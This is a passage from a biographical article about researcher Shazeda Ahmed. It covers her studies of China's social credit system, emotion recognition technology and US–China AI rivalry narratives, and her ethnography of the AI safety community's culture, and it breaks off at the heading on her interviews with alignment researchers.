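# Shazeda Ahmed: From Research on Chinese Technology Policy to the Study of the AI Safety Community

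## Berkeley and the research on China's social credit system, to 2022

Shazeda Ahmed is a researcher in information studies who writes about the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) and about how Chinese technology companies deal with the Chinese state. She received her PhD from the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Her dissertation was about China's social credit system, a set of government programmes that record, publicise and penalise legal and regulatory violations. Some local programmes also give rewards and scores. Since then she has mainly studied the AI safety community, the people and organisations, many with links to effective altruism, who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Her work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology.

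Several ideas from the AI safety community recur in her later work. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People who hold these views often worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many of them expect that risk to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values their designers or users intend.

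### Posts

The magazine ChinaFile lists an article by Ahmed on the Chinese internet from February 2014. In January 2017 the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital security and human rights, published her first post on social credit, *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017). By the following month she was a doctoral student at Berkeley and a former Citizen Lab fellow. In December 2017 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published a report on the social credit system that she wrote with Mareike Ohlberg and Bertram Lang. Her ChinaFile profile, last updated on 31 May 2018, mentions research for Ranking Digital Rights, a project of the think tank New America that reviews technology companies' openness about their practices.

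Ahmed's work over the next few years is harder to date. Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council in New York, lists a Fulbright fellowship at Peking University's law school without giving a year. She did field research there on how companies and the government were building the social credit system together. The ChinaFile profile doesn't mention the fellowship, so it probably began after May 2018. *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, thanks her as a summer fellow at Upturn, a Washington group that works on technology and civil rights.

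By 31 August 2020, when Stanford HAI published *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed*, she held a joint fellowship at HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and CISAC, its centre for research on international security. She was also working there on emotion recognition technology. She was later a visiting researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, though no date for this has been published. According to her biography at the podcast Computer Says Maybe, after her doctorate in 2022 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

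### How the system works

The social credit system began with Chinese officials' belief that tax evasion, academic plagiarism and food-safety scandals persisted because the public lacked information about who was untrustworthy. The system was meant to publish that information and to shame and penalise offenders. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out a plan for 2014 to 2020, and ministries, courts and cities built their own parts of the system.

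*Rule of Trust*, by Chen, Lin and Liu, describes four mechanisms in the social credit system: authorities gather information, share it with one another, label people or firms as trustworthy or not, and impose joint sanctions. Joint sanctions are the unusual mechanism, because after one body finds a violation, other bodies that had nothing to do with the case add their own penalties.

Ahmed gave Stanford HAI the example of a man who evades his taxes and does not turn up when the authorities take him to court. The judge fines him. If he cannot pay, he is not supposed to go on a blacklist, because the courts reserve it for people who can carry out an order and choose not to. If he can pay and still refuses, the court can name him a "judgment defaulter". It then passes his name to the companies whose services the punishment covers. When he tries to book a flight or a seat on a high-speed train,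 the booking platform refuses the sale and tells him why. He may also be unable to send his children to a private school. Chinese law treats all of these as "luxury consumption", and the theory is that a person who can afford luxuries has the money to comply with the court's order.

The court may also publicly shame people on its blacklist. Ahmed described one city that bought advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, showing photographs of people on its intermediate court's blacklists and sometimes offering a reward for information. She had also read news reports of mugshots shown in cinemas before the film. People can get off the list by doing what the court ordered, although Ahmed noted a small debate in China about courts publishing people's names after they have complied.

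Tax is a slightly misleading example. Ahmed presented the system to Stanford HAI as a way to enforce administrative law, but Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes most people on the courts' list as wilful debt defaulters, many of whom would owe money to a private creditor. The courts' list is also only one of many. The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023) calls it the most powerful, but other agencies keep lists for unpaid wages, customs offences and plagiarism. The ChinAI issue that thanks Ahmed is about a teacher who was blacklisted for beating pupils with textbooks.

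No step in this chain requires a score. In DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far*, published in May 2018, the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers pointed out that a person is either on a blacklist or off it, and that no algorithm makes the decision. He still considered the lists severe, since the penalties come on top of the ordinary punishment and their designers meant them to be disproportionate.

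### The belief in a single score

Ahmed spent several years disputing the belief, common outside China, that the Chinese government gives every citizen one score for moral conduct and uses it to decide how they may live. But her first post on the subject shows how easy it was to make that mistake.

*Cashless Society, Cached Data* is mainly about Sesame Credit, a score that users of the payment app Alipay could choose to receive. The company behind it, Ant Financial, was a subsidiary of the e-commerce group Alibaba. The score had five components: credit history, behavioural habits, ability to pay debts, personal information and social networks. High scorers could rent a car without a deposit or get a faster visa to Singapore. The formula was a trade secret, so Ahmed relied on what the company's managers had told journalists. One of them, the technology director, had said that someone who played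 video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, while someone who often bought nappies was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible.

She treated the score as a preview of how a national system might operate, and as one part of a government push to use big data for "social control". She also warned that the authorities could someday cut protesters off from their accounts. In a detail that pointed towards her later research, she wrote that the Supreme People's Court had reportedly given Sesame Credit its blacklist so that defaulters could not buy luxuries on Alibaba's shopping sites. Ahmed asked whether the company also gave data to the state, but did not yet have an answer.

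Three weeks later, in China Digital Times' *China's Social Credit System* (2017), she was more guarded. She had no hard evidence that anyone had blocked a protester's account. She was tired of comparisons with *1984*, because nobody had yet researched the system rigorously and it was bound to change. She said that comparisons with "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people live by their ratings, wrongly implied that everyone in China already had a score and had arranged their life around it. Users on Chinese forums thought the way to raise a Sesame score was to shop more with Alipay, and she suspected that the scheme had much to do with getting a nation of savers to spend. She acknowledged that she was relying on Chinese news, social media, trade journals and web forums, and that she could not yet say how the company scores differed from the pilots that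 more than thirty cities were running.

Creemers traced much of the talk of scoring to journalists who mistook Sesame Credit, a separate, private system, for the state's. Ahmed's January post had not equated the two, but it had put them under one heading.

In her essay "The Messy Truth About Social Credit", which ChinaFile republished from the magazine *Logic* in April 2019, Ahmed wrote that a Google alert brought her a new article on the subject almost every day, and that it was rare to find one without "several factual errors and gross mischaracterizations". A case study in *Global AI Ethics* (2019) lists the main corrections: China had no unified national score, the data that authorities evaluated did not include facial recognition, and state agencies and companies shared information only in some cases, under limited agreements.

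Ahmed acknowledges that some scores exist. She told Stanford HAI that cities were building platforms that considered factors such as tax and social insurance payments and offered small rewards, typically faster licence processing. Most residents did not know their city had one. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes localities that lowered people's scores for quarrelling with neighbours or setting off fireworks at forbidden times. Volunteers did the scoring, and few of these experiments spread.

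In an essay for GLOBALCIT, a citizenship research project at the European University Institute, the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum answered the charge that correcting myths about social credit amounts to defending the Chinese government. Daum, who has translated many of the system's founding documents, argued that the myths draw attention away from real abuses, such as those in Xinjiang, and from the system's actual faults. If the system mostly enforces existing laws, then critics should ask whether those laws are just, including those that limit speech. Ahmed similarly said in 2020 that the myths were false but parts of the real system were troubling.

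### The dissertation

Her dissertation, *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System* (2022), takes up a question she had left open in 2017: what passes between technology companies and the state. Ahmed argues that the companies helped shape the system, each guided by its own interests and by what it thought it could get away with. She calls this joint building co-production. The usual view had been that Beijing designed the system and ordered the companies to build it.

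The research was qualitative and drew on interviews in China. An embargo kept the full text from readers until 12 September 2026, and the abstract does not say how many interviews she held or where. Access was a problem. In August 2020 she had only just received ethical approval to speak to people on blacklists, and she did not expect to do so until she could safely return to China. She was also still trying to work out how courts sent their lists to companies.

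Ahmed explains why companies had room for manoeuvre using the idea of "structured uncertainty", which she borrows from Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree, two scholars of Chinese industrial policy. The central government set vague goals and gave little guidance on how to meet them. Companies did not know exactly what compliance required, so they had to guess and could do so in their own favour.

The largest platforms did so early. Ahmed calls them "credit norm entrepreneurs", a term from the Chinese legal scholar Shen Kui, because state bodies that wanted to reward "trustworthy" citizens later tried to copy features the platforms had designed.

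The most detailed part of the argument concerns data. Ahmed studied three large companies, in financial technology, ride-hailing and food delivery, and found at least four ways in which they controlled what the state could do with their information:

- They resisted orders from government bodies that they judged to lack the authority to give them.
- They tried out internal ratings of their own users, so as to comply with a coming law before the state could dictate the terms.
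- They handed over aggregated figures, for instance on ride-hailing passengers' unpaid debts, in place of individual records.
- They built narrow channels for a single purpose, such as the monitoring of food-safety incidents.

Local governments held back too. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she recalled that city officials distrusted company data they could not verify and feared they would exceed their powers if they "double-punished" someone already on a blacklist. This obstacle may have been more durable than corporate resistance, since it did not depend on a company's willingness to refuse.

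Data moved more freely from the state to the companies. Ahmed examined an e-commerce firm and a news app that worked with courts across China to evaluate, penalise and shame those who defaulted on court judgments. This work extended the courts' reach and gave the companies government data and a line of business. Alibaba had gone further by 2020, when Ahmed told Stanford HAI that it was running online auctions of land, cars and office supplies seized by courts.

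Hundreds of smaller firms did the less visible work. They won procurement contracts to build the hardware and software for provincial and city databases and scoring platforms. They too benefited from the policy's vagueness. Local officials often did not know what the central government wanted, so the firms sold them consultations and training sessions, and explained the policy documents to the public. Because the firms taught officials what the policy required and then sold them the means to meet it, they had a good deal of influence over what the policy became.

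Ahmed concludes that the system failed by its own standard because it relied too heavily on technical fixes and did not strengthen social trust. An ambitious attempt to change citizens' behaviour became a form of "performative governance", the political scientist Iza Ding's term for officials' efforts to appease the public without meeting its demands. Ding had applied the term mainly to bureaucrats who lack the resources to do more. Ahmed extends it to well-resourced courts and ministries, which worked with technology firms to present a facade of good government. She adds that the talk of missing information may have drawn attention away from how the state and the technology industry had themselves damaged trust, sometimes in the same fields where companies were handing out rewards.

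MERICS's *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* independently supports the charge that the system was performative. It reports that 28 cities claimed to have collected 10 billion pieces of data by mid-2020, more than 70 for each resident, and that local officials had a strong incentive to inflate such numbers because they help with promotion. Cities that gathered more data appeared to blacklist fewer people. But the same article cites the Supreme People's Court's estimate that the system had helped to recover 17.08 billion yuan ($2.66 billion) from judgment defaulters. The court also has an interest in reporting a large figure, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the blacklist helped creditors, whether or not it increased trust. The charge fits the city platforms better than the courts, though Ahmed applies it to both. When asked in 2020 whether the system worked,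 she had said that she did not know.

### Scholars who see stronger control

Other researchers have described social credit as a serious advance in surveillance. *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, by Liang, Das and colleagues, conflicts most sharply with Ahmed's account. Written before the 2020 deadline, it described the system as on track for full deployment on 1.4 billion citizens, with centralised data platforms and with rewards and punishments based on credit scores. Much of this was based on the government's plans and has not happened. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found that social credit was still the least digitised of China's monitoring projects and depended heavily on human investigations and decisions. Adam Knight's Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better*, reached the compatible conclusion that the Communist Party's vision for the system often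 clashed with how it was carried out in practice.

The legal scholars Cheung and Chen make an argument in *From Datafication to Data State* that is harder to dismiss. They define a "data state" as a model of government that can monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. They object that the system judges people out of context. Ahmed had raised this worry in 2017 with the case of a woman who used her son's subway pass and was fined as if she had stolen the fare. Cheung and Chen's argument does not depend on a national score or on Alibaba's obedience. A blacklist that works badly across the country can still trap someone listed by mistake, and a study of companies and officials might not find such cases.

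In *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, Lin and Milhaupt analyse the scores that Zhejiang province gives to businesses, and suggest that China may be moving towards "surveillance state capitalism". Ahmed's correction of the myth concerns citizens and does not apply to companies, which do receive government scores.

MERICS, Ahmed's former employer, also rejects the dystopian account of the social credit system, but it disagrees with her about the role of private firms. It wrote in a 2021 report that the private technology sector "continues to be excluded" from developing the official system, while Ahmed describes private firms building the system's databases and advising its officials. They may partly be using different definitions. If MERICS means that Sesame Credit and similar ratings stayed outside the official system, Ahmed would agree. But the hundreds of contractors in her study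 were also private technology firms, and her evidence indicates that they were closely involved in developing it.

Recent research presented in Sinica Podcast's *Governing Digital China* tends to support Ahmed's general point that platform companies bargain with the state. It also gives ordinary users a part in the bargaining, a role that Ahmed's dissertation largely leaves out.

Her findings belong to a particular period. In a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she said she was not surprised that Beijing had begun to rein in its largest technology companies after so much "room for experimentation". She later told UCLA DataX that the companies' freedom to regulate themselves had since narrowed. The government is still pursuing the social credit project. In 2025 the central party and state offices issued new Opinions on improving social credit, which *The Future of a Smart Society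 with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics* (2025) describes as the first significant high-level general statement on the subject since 2014.

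## Discrimination data, emotion recognition and the US–China technology rivalry, 2018–2022

Ahmed published several collaborative projects while working on her dissertation. One, from her fellowship at Upturn, was about American civil rights law. The others were about Chinese technology and, increasingly, how Americans talked about it.

### Testing for discrimination without the data

A lender can't check whether its software charges Black borrowers more than white ones without knowing which borrowers are Black. Outside the mortgage business, US law largely forbids lenders to ask. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019), a paper for the machine learning fairness conference FAT*, examines this problem and compares the law and company practice in credit, employment and health care.

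Their clearest example is Ally Financial, a car-loan company. In 2013 two federal agencies found that it had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers, and Ally agreed to an $80 million settlement. The regulator had no record of which customers belonged to a minority, so it estimated this from their surnames and where they lived. Some white customers received cheques for discrimination they had not suffered.

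Mortgage lenders have records of applicants' sex, race and ethnicity because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to report this information. If an applicant declines to provide it, the lender may guess from appearance and surname. For other consumer loans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act mostly bans collecting it, because regulators feared that lenders who knew an applicant's race would use it to discriminate. The Federal Reserve considered relaxing the ban in 1995 and again in 1998. Supporters of the change pointed out that the predicted abuse had not happened in mortgages, but lenders complained about the cost, and the Federal Reserve kept the ban in 2003.

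The rules differ in other sectors. Private employers with 100 or more staff must report the sex and race of their workforce every year. Many health insurers once thought it was illegal to collect such data, but began doing so voluntarily after a 2003 report on unequal treatment. Job boards and social networks mostly fall outside these rules, and many don't collect this data because it might reveal disparities they would find hard to fix.

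Bogen and colleagues found no consistent principle behind the differences. They argued that a disparity is hard to correct if nobody has measured it, but they did not claim that collecting the data makes lending or hiring fairer. The Ally case supports a slightly weaker point, since the agencies detected the overcharging but could not compensate the right people.

### Emotion recognition in China

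Ahmed wrote *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) for the British human rights group ARTICLE 19 with Vidushi Marda, a lawyer there. It covers China's market for emotion recognition, software marketed as able to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or bodies. Ahmed and Marda found 27 firms by searching Chinese academic databases, a company directory, news coverage and company websites. Much of their evidence on performance therefore comes from the sellers, and in some cases they could not tell whether a camera was reading emotions or only recognising faces.

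Police forces bought systems to pick suspicious people out of a crowd, to watch people they had already identified as a threat, and to interrogate suspects. They also supplied companies with data. Interrogation software from a start-up called Miaodong was reportedly right only half the time. After police in Liupanshui gave the company archived interrogation videos, the company put the software's accuracy at 80 per cent. Another firm, Xinktech, worked with officers to label more than 2,000 hours of footage. A third, EmoKit, argued in its marketing that stricter rules on evidence had left local police struggling to solve cases in time and in urgent need of new technology.

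Schools used the cameras to measure students' attention. At Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, a system from the surveillance company Hikvision scanned students' faces every 30 seconds and graded them A, B or C. Anyone who rested their head on the desk too often got a C. Some students learned to stare straight ahead, and some noticed attentive classmates getting a C. At a school in Inner Mongolia that used a different system, students unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

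The uses in driving were milder. A reporter who tested a Great Wall Motors car found that the car played livelier music when it registered anger. The insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that used drivers' expressions to predict accident risk. Researchers in Xi'an proposed using toll booth cameras to spot likely fare evaders by their faces and a "highway traveller credit database" to share the results with the police. Marda and Ahmed found no sign that anyone had tried this.

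Most of these products rely on a theory the psychologist Paul Ekman developed in the 1960s, that people everywhere show the same few emotions through the same facial expressions. Marda and Ahmed argued that scientists have largely rejected this theory. They cited a review of about 1,000 papers, which concluded that too little is known about how faces express emotion to base important decisions on it. Other researchers had found only a weak association between six basic emotions and the expressions supposed to go with them. Lauren Rhue also found evidence of racial bias when she ran photographs of basketball players through two commercial programs. Software from the Chinese company Megvii rated Black faces as twice as angry as white ones, and Microsoft's rated them as three times as angry.

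ARTICLE 19 called for a ban on the development, sale, use, import and export of emotion recognition technology. It argued that even a more accurate version would violate rights such as privacy and the right against self-incrimination. This argument is important because the scientific one may not last, since some Chinese academics had responded to the classroom errors by asking for more data. But a total ban is harder to justify for cars, because Chinese manufacturers group fatigue detection with emotion recognition, and a system that counts yawns does not depend on Ekman's theory. AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, which quotes Ahmed, lists checking a motorist's face for distress among the benign uses.

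Taigusys, a company that sold to prisons and schools, defended its product as a way to stop violence. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Chen, speaking for the company, cited an attack in which a security guard stabbed 41 people and said that technology could have prevented it. Chen's argument assumes that an attack can be predicted from a person's face, which is the point in dispute.

Ahmed was also troubled that companies would build Chinese conceptions of race into technology and sell it abroad, as she told the Guardian in remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduced. Baidu and Taigusys both offered face-analysis tools that included "yellow" as a racial category. But Marda and Ahmed had found no company with immediate plans to export, and Rhue found racial bias in American software too. American practice had also influenced China. Chinese police researchers and vendors justified emotion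 recognition by citing an American airport programme that trained officers to spot suspicious expressions, but left out that US government auditors had criticised its scientific basis.

### Techno-nationalism

Ahmed had already looked at how the Chinese government uses claims about security. In *China's long game in techno-nationalism* (2018), she and Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, compared four attempts to regulate information technology: encryption rules in 1999, a domestic wireless standard in 2004, the Green Dam filtering software in 2009, and the cybersecurity law that came into force in 2017.

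Ahmed and Weber found that each measure went through the same three stages. First, the Chinese government announced a vague and sweeping measure in the name of national security, and foreign companies and governments protested. It then suspended or postponed the measure without withdrawing it, and Western media reported a victory for trade. Later, when attention had shifted, the Chinese government passed a modified version and enforced part of it. Each round achieved less than foreign firms had feared, but the effects accumulated. They concluded that the main aim was to make China's technology industry more competitive, and that security in the narrow sense came second.

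All four measures affected foreign firms, so the choice of cases may make trade look more important than it was. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment essay traced the Chinese leadership's strategic view of technology to the Korean War and described its first forms as mostly military. In testimony to a US congressional commission, the China specialist Graham Webster treated security and development as motives that work together. If they do, it may not be possible to rank them.

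### The argument about a "tech Cold War"

By 2021 Ahmed was studying the American account of the rivalry. That account was fairly new. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 publications, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article, which referred to an earlier essay on AI by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. China had published a national plan for AI a year before the *Wired* article.

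Ahmed made her case in the introduction to a series of essays for the AI Now Institute on common beliefs about China and AI. She wrote it with Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, and Amba Kak, who worked there. The first essay was by Alexandria Williams, a journalist who had worked for a Chinese technology firm and then reported on Chinese technology in Africa. Ahmed also made her case in a late 2021 interview with The Markup, an American news outlet that covers technology.

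Ahmed begins with the tendency to treat China as a single actor directed by an all-powerful state. Whittaker and colleagues objected that this leaves out Chinese gig workers who protest their conditions and the public debate in China over facial recognition. Ahmed's other research gives more detailed evidence, as she had found companies that refused officials' requests for data and a Shanghai professor who wanted the classroom cameras taken down.

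Treating China as a single actor makes it easy to describe the competition as a "values war" between democratic and authoritarian AI. The three authors pointed out that this framing implies other countries have no values of their own and are waiting to receive them from one side. It also equates US national security with the interests of the few companies that can build advanced AI.

Technology companies can present any restriction on them as helping China. Ahmed told The Markup that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had used this "China defense" in Congress. Whittaker called the threat from China "a really convenient narrative" in a comment reproduced in AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. Ahmed saw a similar effect in military policy, where the fear that China would soon have better autonomous weapons kept Americans from discussing whether they wanted such weapons.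 She was then working with Nantina Vgontzas and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman on a paper about the narrative's effects on technology policy, military AI and labour.

Meanwhile, the Chinese government was regulating its own companies aggressively. It had stopped a $34 billion share offering by Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. These actions complicate the argument that regulation would hand victory to China, but Ahmed did not present China as a model. She noted that a proposed rule against personalised pricing included no way to audit companies, and said she always asks how such measures serve the state's power and image.

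Ahmed showed that executives make this argument, but she did not point to a particular law that it had stopped. The China threat also costs some companies money. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared in March 2025 to suggest that China should have access to the best American AI hardware, because security took priority over sales. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) still supports the argument about impunity, calling the story of an existential contest with China a convenient shield against efforts to rein in the industry.

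### The Japanese precedent

Ahmed thinks something similar happened in the 1980s. She told UCLA DataX that Japan had planned an AI programme to support a shrinking workforce and care for its elderly, but people at Stanford and in the US military presented it as a militarised attempt to take over the world. This helped raise money for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An "AI winter", a period of low funding and lost confidence, soon followed.

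Most of this agrees with *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of AI in the United States. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, with a budget of $500 million over ten years. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, praised it in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. American funders had stopped believing AI researchers' promises, and Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the threat of Japan to win them back. DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative followed. One person gave "We've got the money" as the reason it was already a success, at a conference on the initiative.

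The alarm over Japan was less military than Ahmed suggests. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan would dominate the "knowledge industry" and so become the leading industrial power. They called an American response essential to national defence, but the danger they described was economic. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, Birss's review from the time, also presents the book as an urgent call to respond to the loss of American dominance in computing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck still exaggerated the threat, since the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products.

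Garvey also qualifies the comparison, writing that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". He cites China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its policy of "military-civil fusion". Webster cautions that such plans express ambitions and do not always describe what officials expect to happen. Still, China's plan has a military role, unlike Japan's project.

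### The security case

The security case that He and Heeks set out from the literature they reviewed does not depend on Zuckerberg's motives, because a threat can be real even if the people who warn about it profit from the warning. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, and governments cannot contain it geographically as they can missiles. The Chinese military has been moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and its experts describe AI as a focus of competition between major powers. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that the United States could take its superiority for granted, as the Royal Navy did when the aircraft carrier arrived.

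Ahmed's own research supports part of this case. She and Marda described police forces that could give start-ups large archives of interrogation video, with little sign of public oversight. EmoKit claimed to have a military contract worth 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). Chinese companies may bargain with city officials over user data and still work closely with the police and the army.

Some critics reply that China's abilities are exaggerated. He and Heeks cite a 2024 count of notable machine-learning models, which found 61 from the United States and 15 from China. The gap has since narrowed, and a government does not need the world's best models to use AI in weapons or surveillance.

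Ahmed accepted that some of the security concerns were real, but she complained to The Markup that Washington treated everything as part of the threat and acted without thinking about the long-term consequences. Her criticism is compatible with much of the security case, since a legislator could vote both to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military and to restrain Facebook by law.

Autonomous weapons are more difficult because restraint by one side may help the other. Luisa Rodriguez's guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast rejected the idea of an arms race in spending, since AI is only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, but he still feared that competition could push armed forces to hand control to machines. That risk is a good reason for the public debate Ahmed wanted, but an American debate alone would not remove the competitive pressure.

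Ahmed later told UCLA DataX that she came to study the AI safety community by watching the story of an AI race turn into one about a race to build AGI.

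## Princeton and the study of the AI safety community, 2022–2024

Ahmed has also given accounts of how she came to the subject that begin before the AGI race. In a podcast interview with Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), she said that ideas such as effective altruism had been around her throughout her time at Berkeley, and that she kept seeing the people who held them at academic and industry events on AI. She described them as tight-knit and well placed to have influence, but not mainstream. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that she had learned about effective altruism in 2019 from Bay Area acquaintances who were in China during her fieldwork there. Some of them wore EA merchandise while telling her that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

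In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues chose to study the AI safety community because they expected this money to give an already close community much more influence. She was especially curious about the outsiders who took the money. Some were computer science professors who used a grant to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and, by her account, never looked into the ideas behind the fund.

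FTX then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed remembers asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community had disappeared by 2023. They reasoned that it would still show how a cycle of AI hype works and what it can lead people to believe. By 2024 the community was larger than before.

These accounts are compatible. Meeting these people explains how she recognised the community, and the Future Fund explains why she began studying it in 2022. The account about the AGI race may partly reflect hindsight, because in 2024 she gave the Future Fund as the reason.

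### The article and its method

At Princeton's CITP, Ahmed worked with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. A CITP seminar notice describes two projects the five then had in progress, one on the culture of the AI safety community and the other on the daily work of people in alignment. Ahmed also worked with Jaźwińska on later research. According to UCLA DataX, that research has made her increasingly critical of how the media portray the field.

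The first project became a preprint, "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety", in November 2023. *Whose Safety?* (2026) still cites this version. The final version, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, came out in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. It examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and maintain the AI safety community.

The theory comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, whose 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that they established results in quite different ways. An epistemic culture is a group's practices and shared assumptions for producing and certifying knowledge. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) applies the term to AI research in general and traces such cultures in the United States to a bargain after the Second World War.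 Funders let scientists set their own agenda and judge their own work, and expected useful technology and advice in return. AI safety differed in that a major funder, Bankman-Fried, was himself an effective altruist.

Ahmed also models her work on that of the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, in the 1980s and 1990s. Forsythe asked what these people thought they were doing when they did AI. Ahmed told Overthink that this was her question too.

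Ahmed and her co-authors also call the group an "epistemic community", by which they mean one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The usual definition, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes, is stricter and requires a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Ahmed and her co-authors can therefore use the term without granting that the AI safety community's members are experts, as the usual definition would require.

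The researchers started with the Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a careers website linked to effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it with others, such as AI ethics researchers. Starting from a single funder is a practical way into a community, but it favours the conclusion that the members are connected, since a fund with a mission tends to support people who share that mission.

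### Four sites

The article traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then examines four "core sites" where the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

The first is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours lists jobs by cause and judges causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ahmed summarised its early case for AI safety as the claim that plenty of people worked on AI ethics and hardly anyone worked on existential risk. She thinks the money has since made that argument out of date. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* introduced the site's long profile of AI risk to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. He had written the profile mainly for people who had spent time on the careers site but knew little else about effective altruism. A former adviser at 80,000 Hours recalls speaking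 with hundreds of people who wanted to work on AI risk and did not know where to start.

The second site is forecasting, which includes predictions of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, for example, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the field's progress, and its organiser says the surveys have drawn substantial attention. The respondents are AI researchers in general, not just members of the AI safety community.

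The third site is research papers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way for machine learning researchers to assess how their work affects existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) applies this method in an appendix called an "X-Risk Sheet". To explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, it argues that automated forecasts could help political leaders settle questions of fact, and so lower the risk of a conflict that would speed up the use of AI in weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika were open about wanting to shape the field. They wrote that high-quality research can set precedents, and that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts".

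Prize competitions are the fourth. The Future Fund ran one on AI, and after its collapse Open Philanthropy, another large funder, ran a successor. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest awarded $225,000 to six essays. The organisers wanted new considerations that might change the funder's views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The contest partly fits Ahmed's account, since a funder with a stake in the question chose the winners, but it also paid people to challenge that funder's views.

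Fields outside AI safety hold contests too. An essay published by 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, describes an "epistemic culture of contests" in protein folding, where research groups compete every two years to predict the structures of proteins. The organisers can compare each entry with a structure measured in the laboratory. Nobody can yet check an essay on the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, so the judges' opinions matter more.

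Ahmed and her colleagues open with a scenario that shows how the sites reinforce one another. A computer science student interested in AI ethics joins a student group at an American university. The group reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and the student finds web forums that debate the same ideas. Discussions there about how to do the most good lead the student to a career in reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends free time reading safety papers posted on the forums. Eventually the student notices that the same community is shaping how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

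The scenario doesn't include forecasts or prizes, but both would fit. A forecast that AGI is ten years away makes the career choice urgent, and a prize can pay the student to write the next essay for the forum. Each site supplies another with readers, authors or reasons to act. Because the student is invented, the scenario isn't evidence of how many people follow the whole path. The professors who took Future Fund money for a semester's research apparently followed very little of it.

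According to Ahmed's interviews, many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and a few came from philosophy or physics. They had often read the same books: Bostrom's, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Much of the research on the forums was not peer-reviewed, and people built on one another's posts quickly because they thought the problem was urgent.

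### The interviews with alignment researchers

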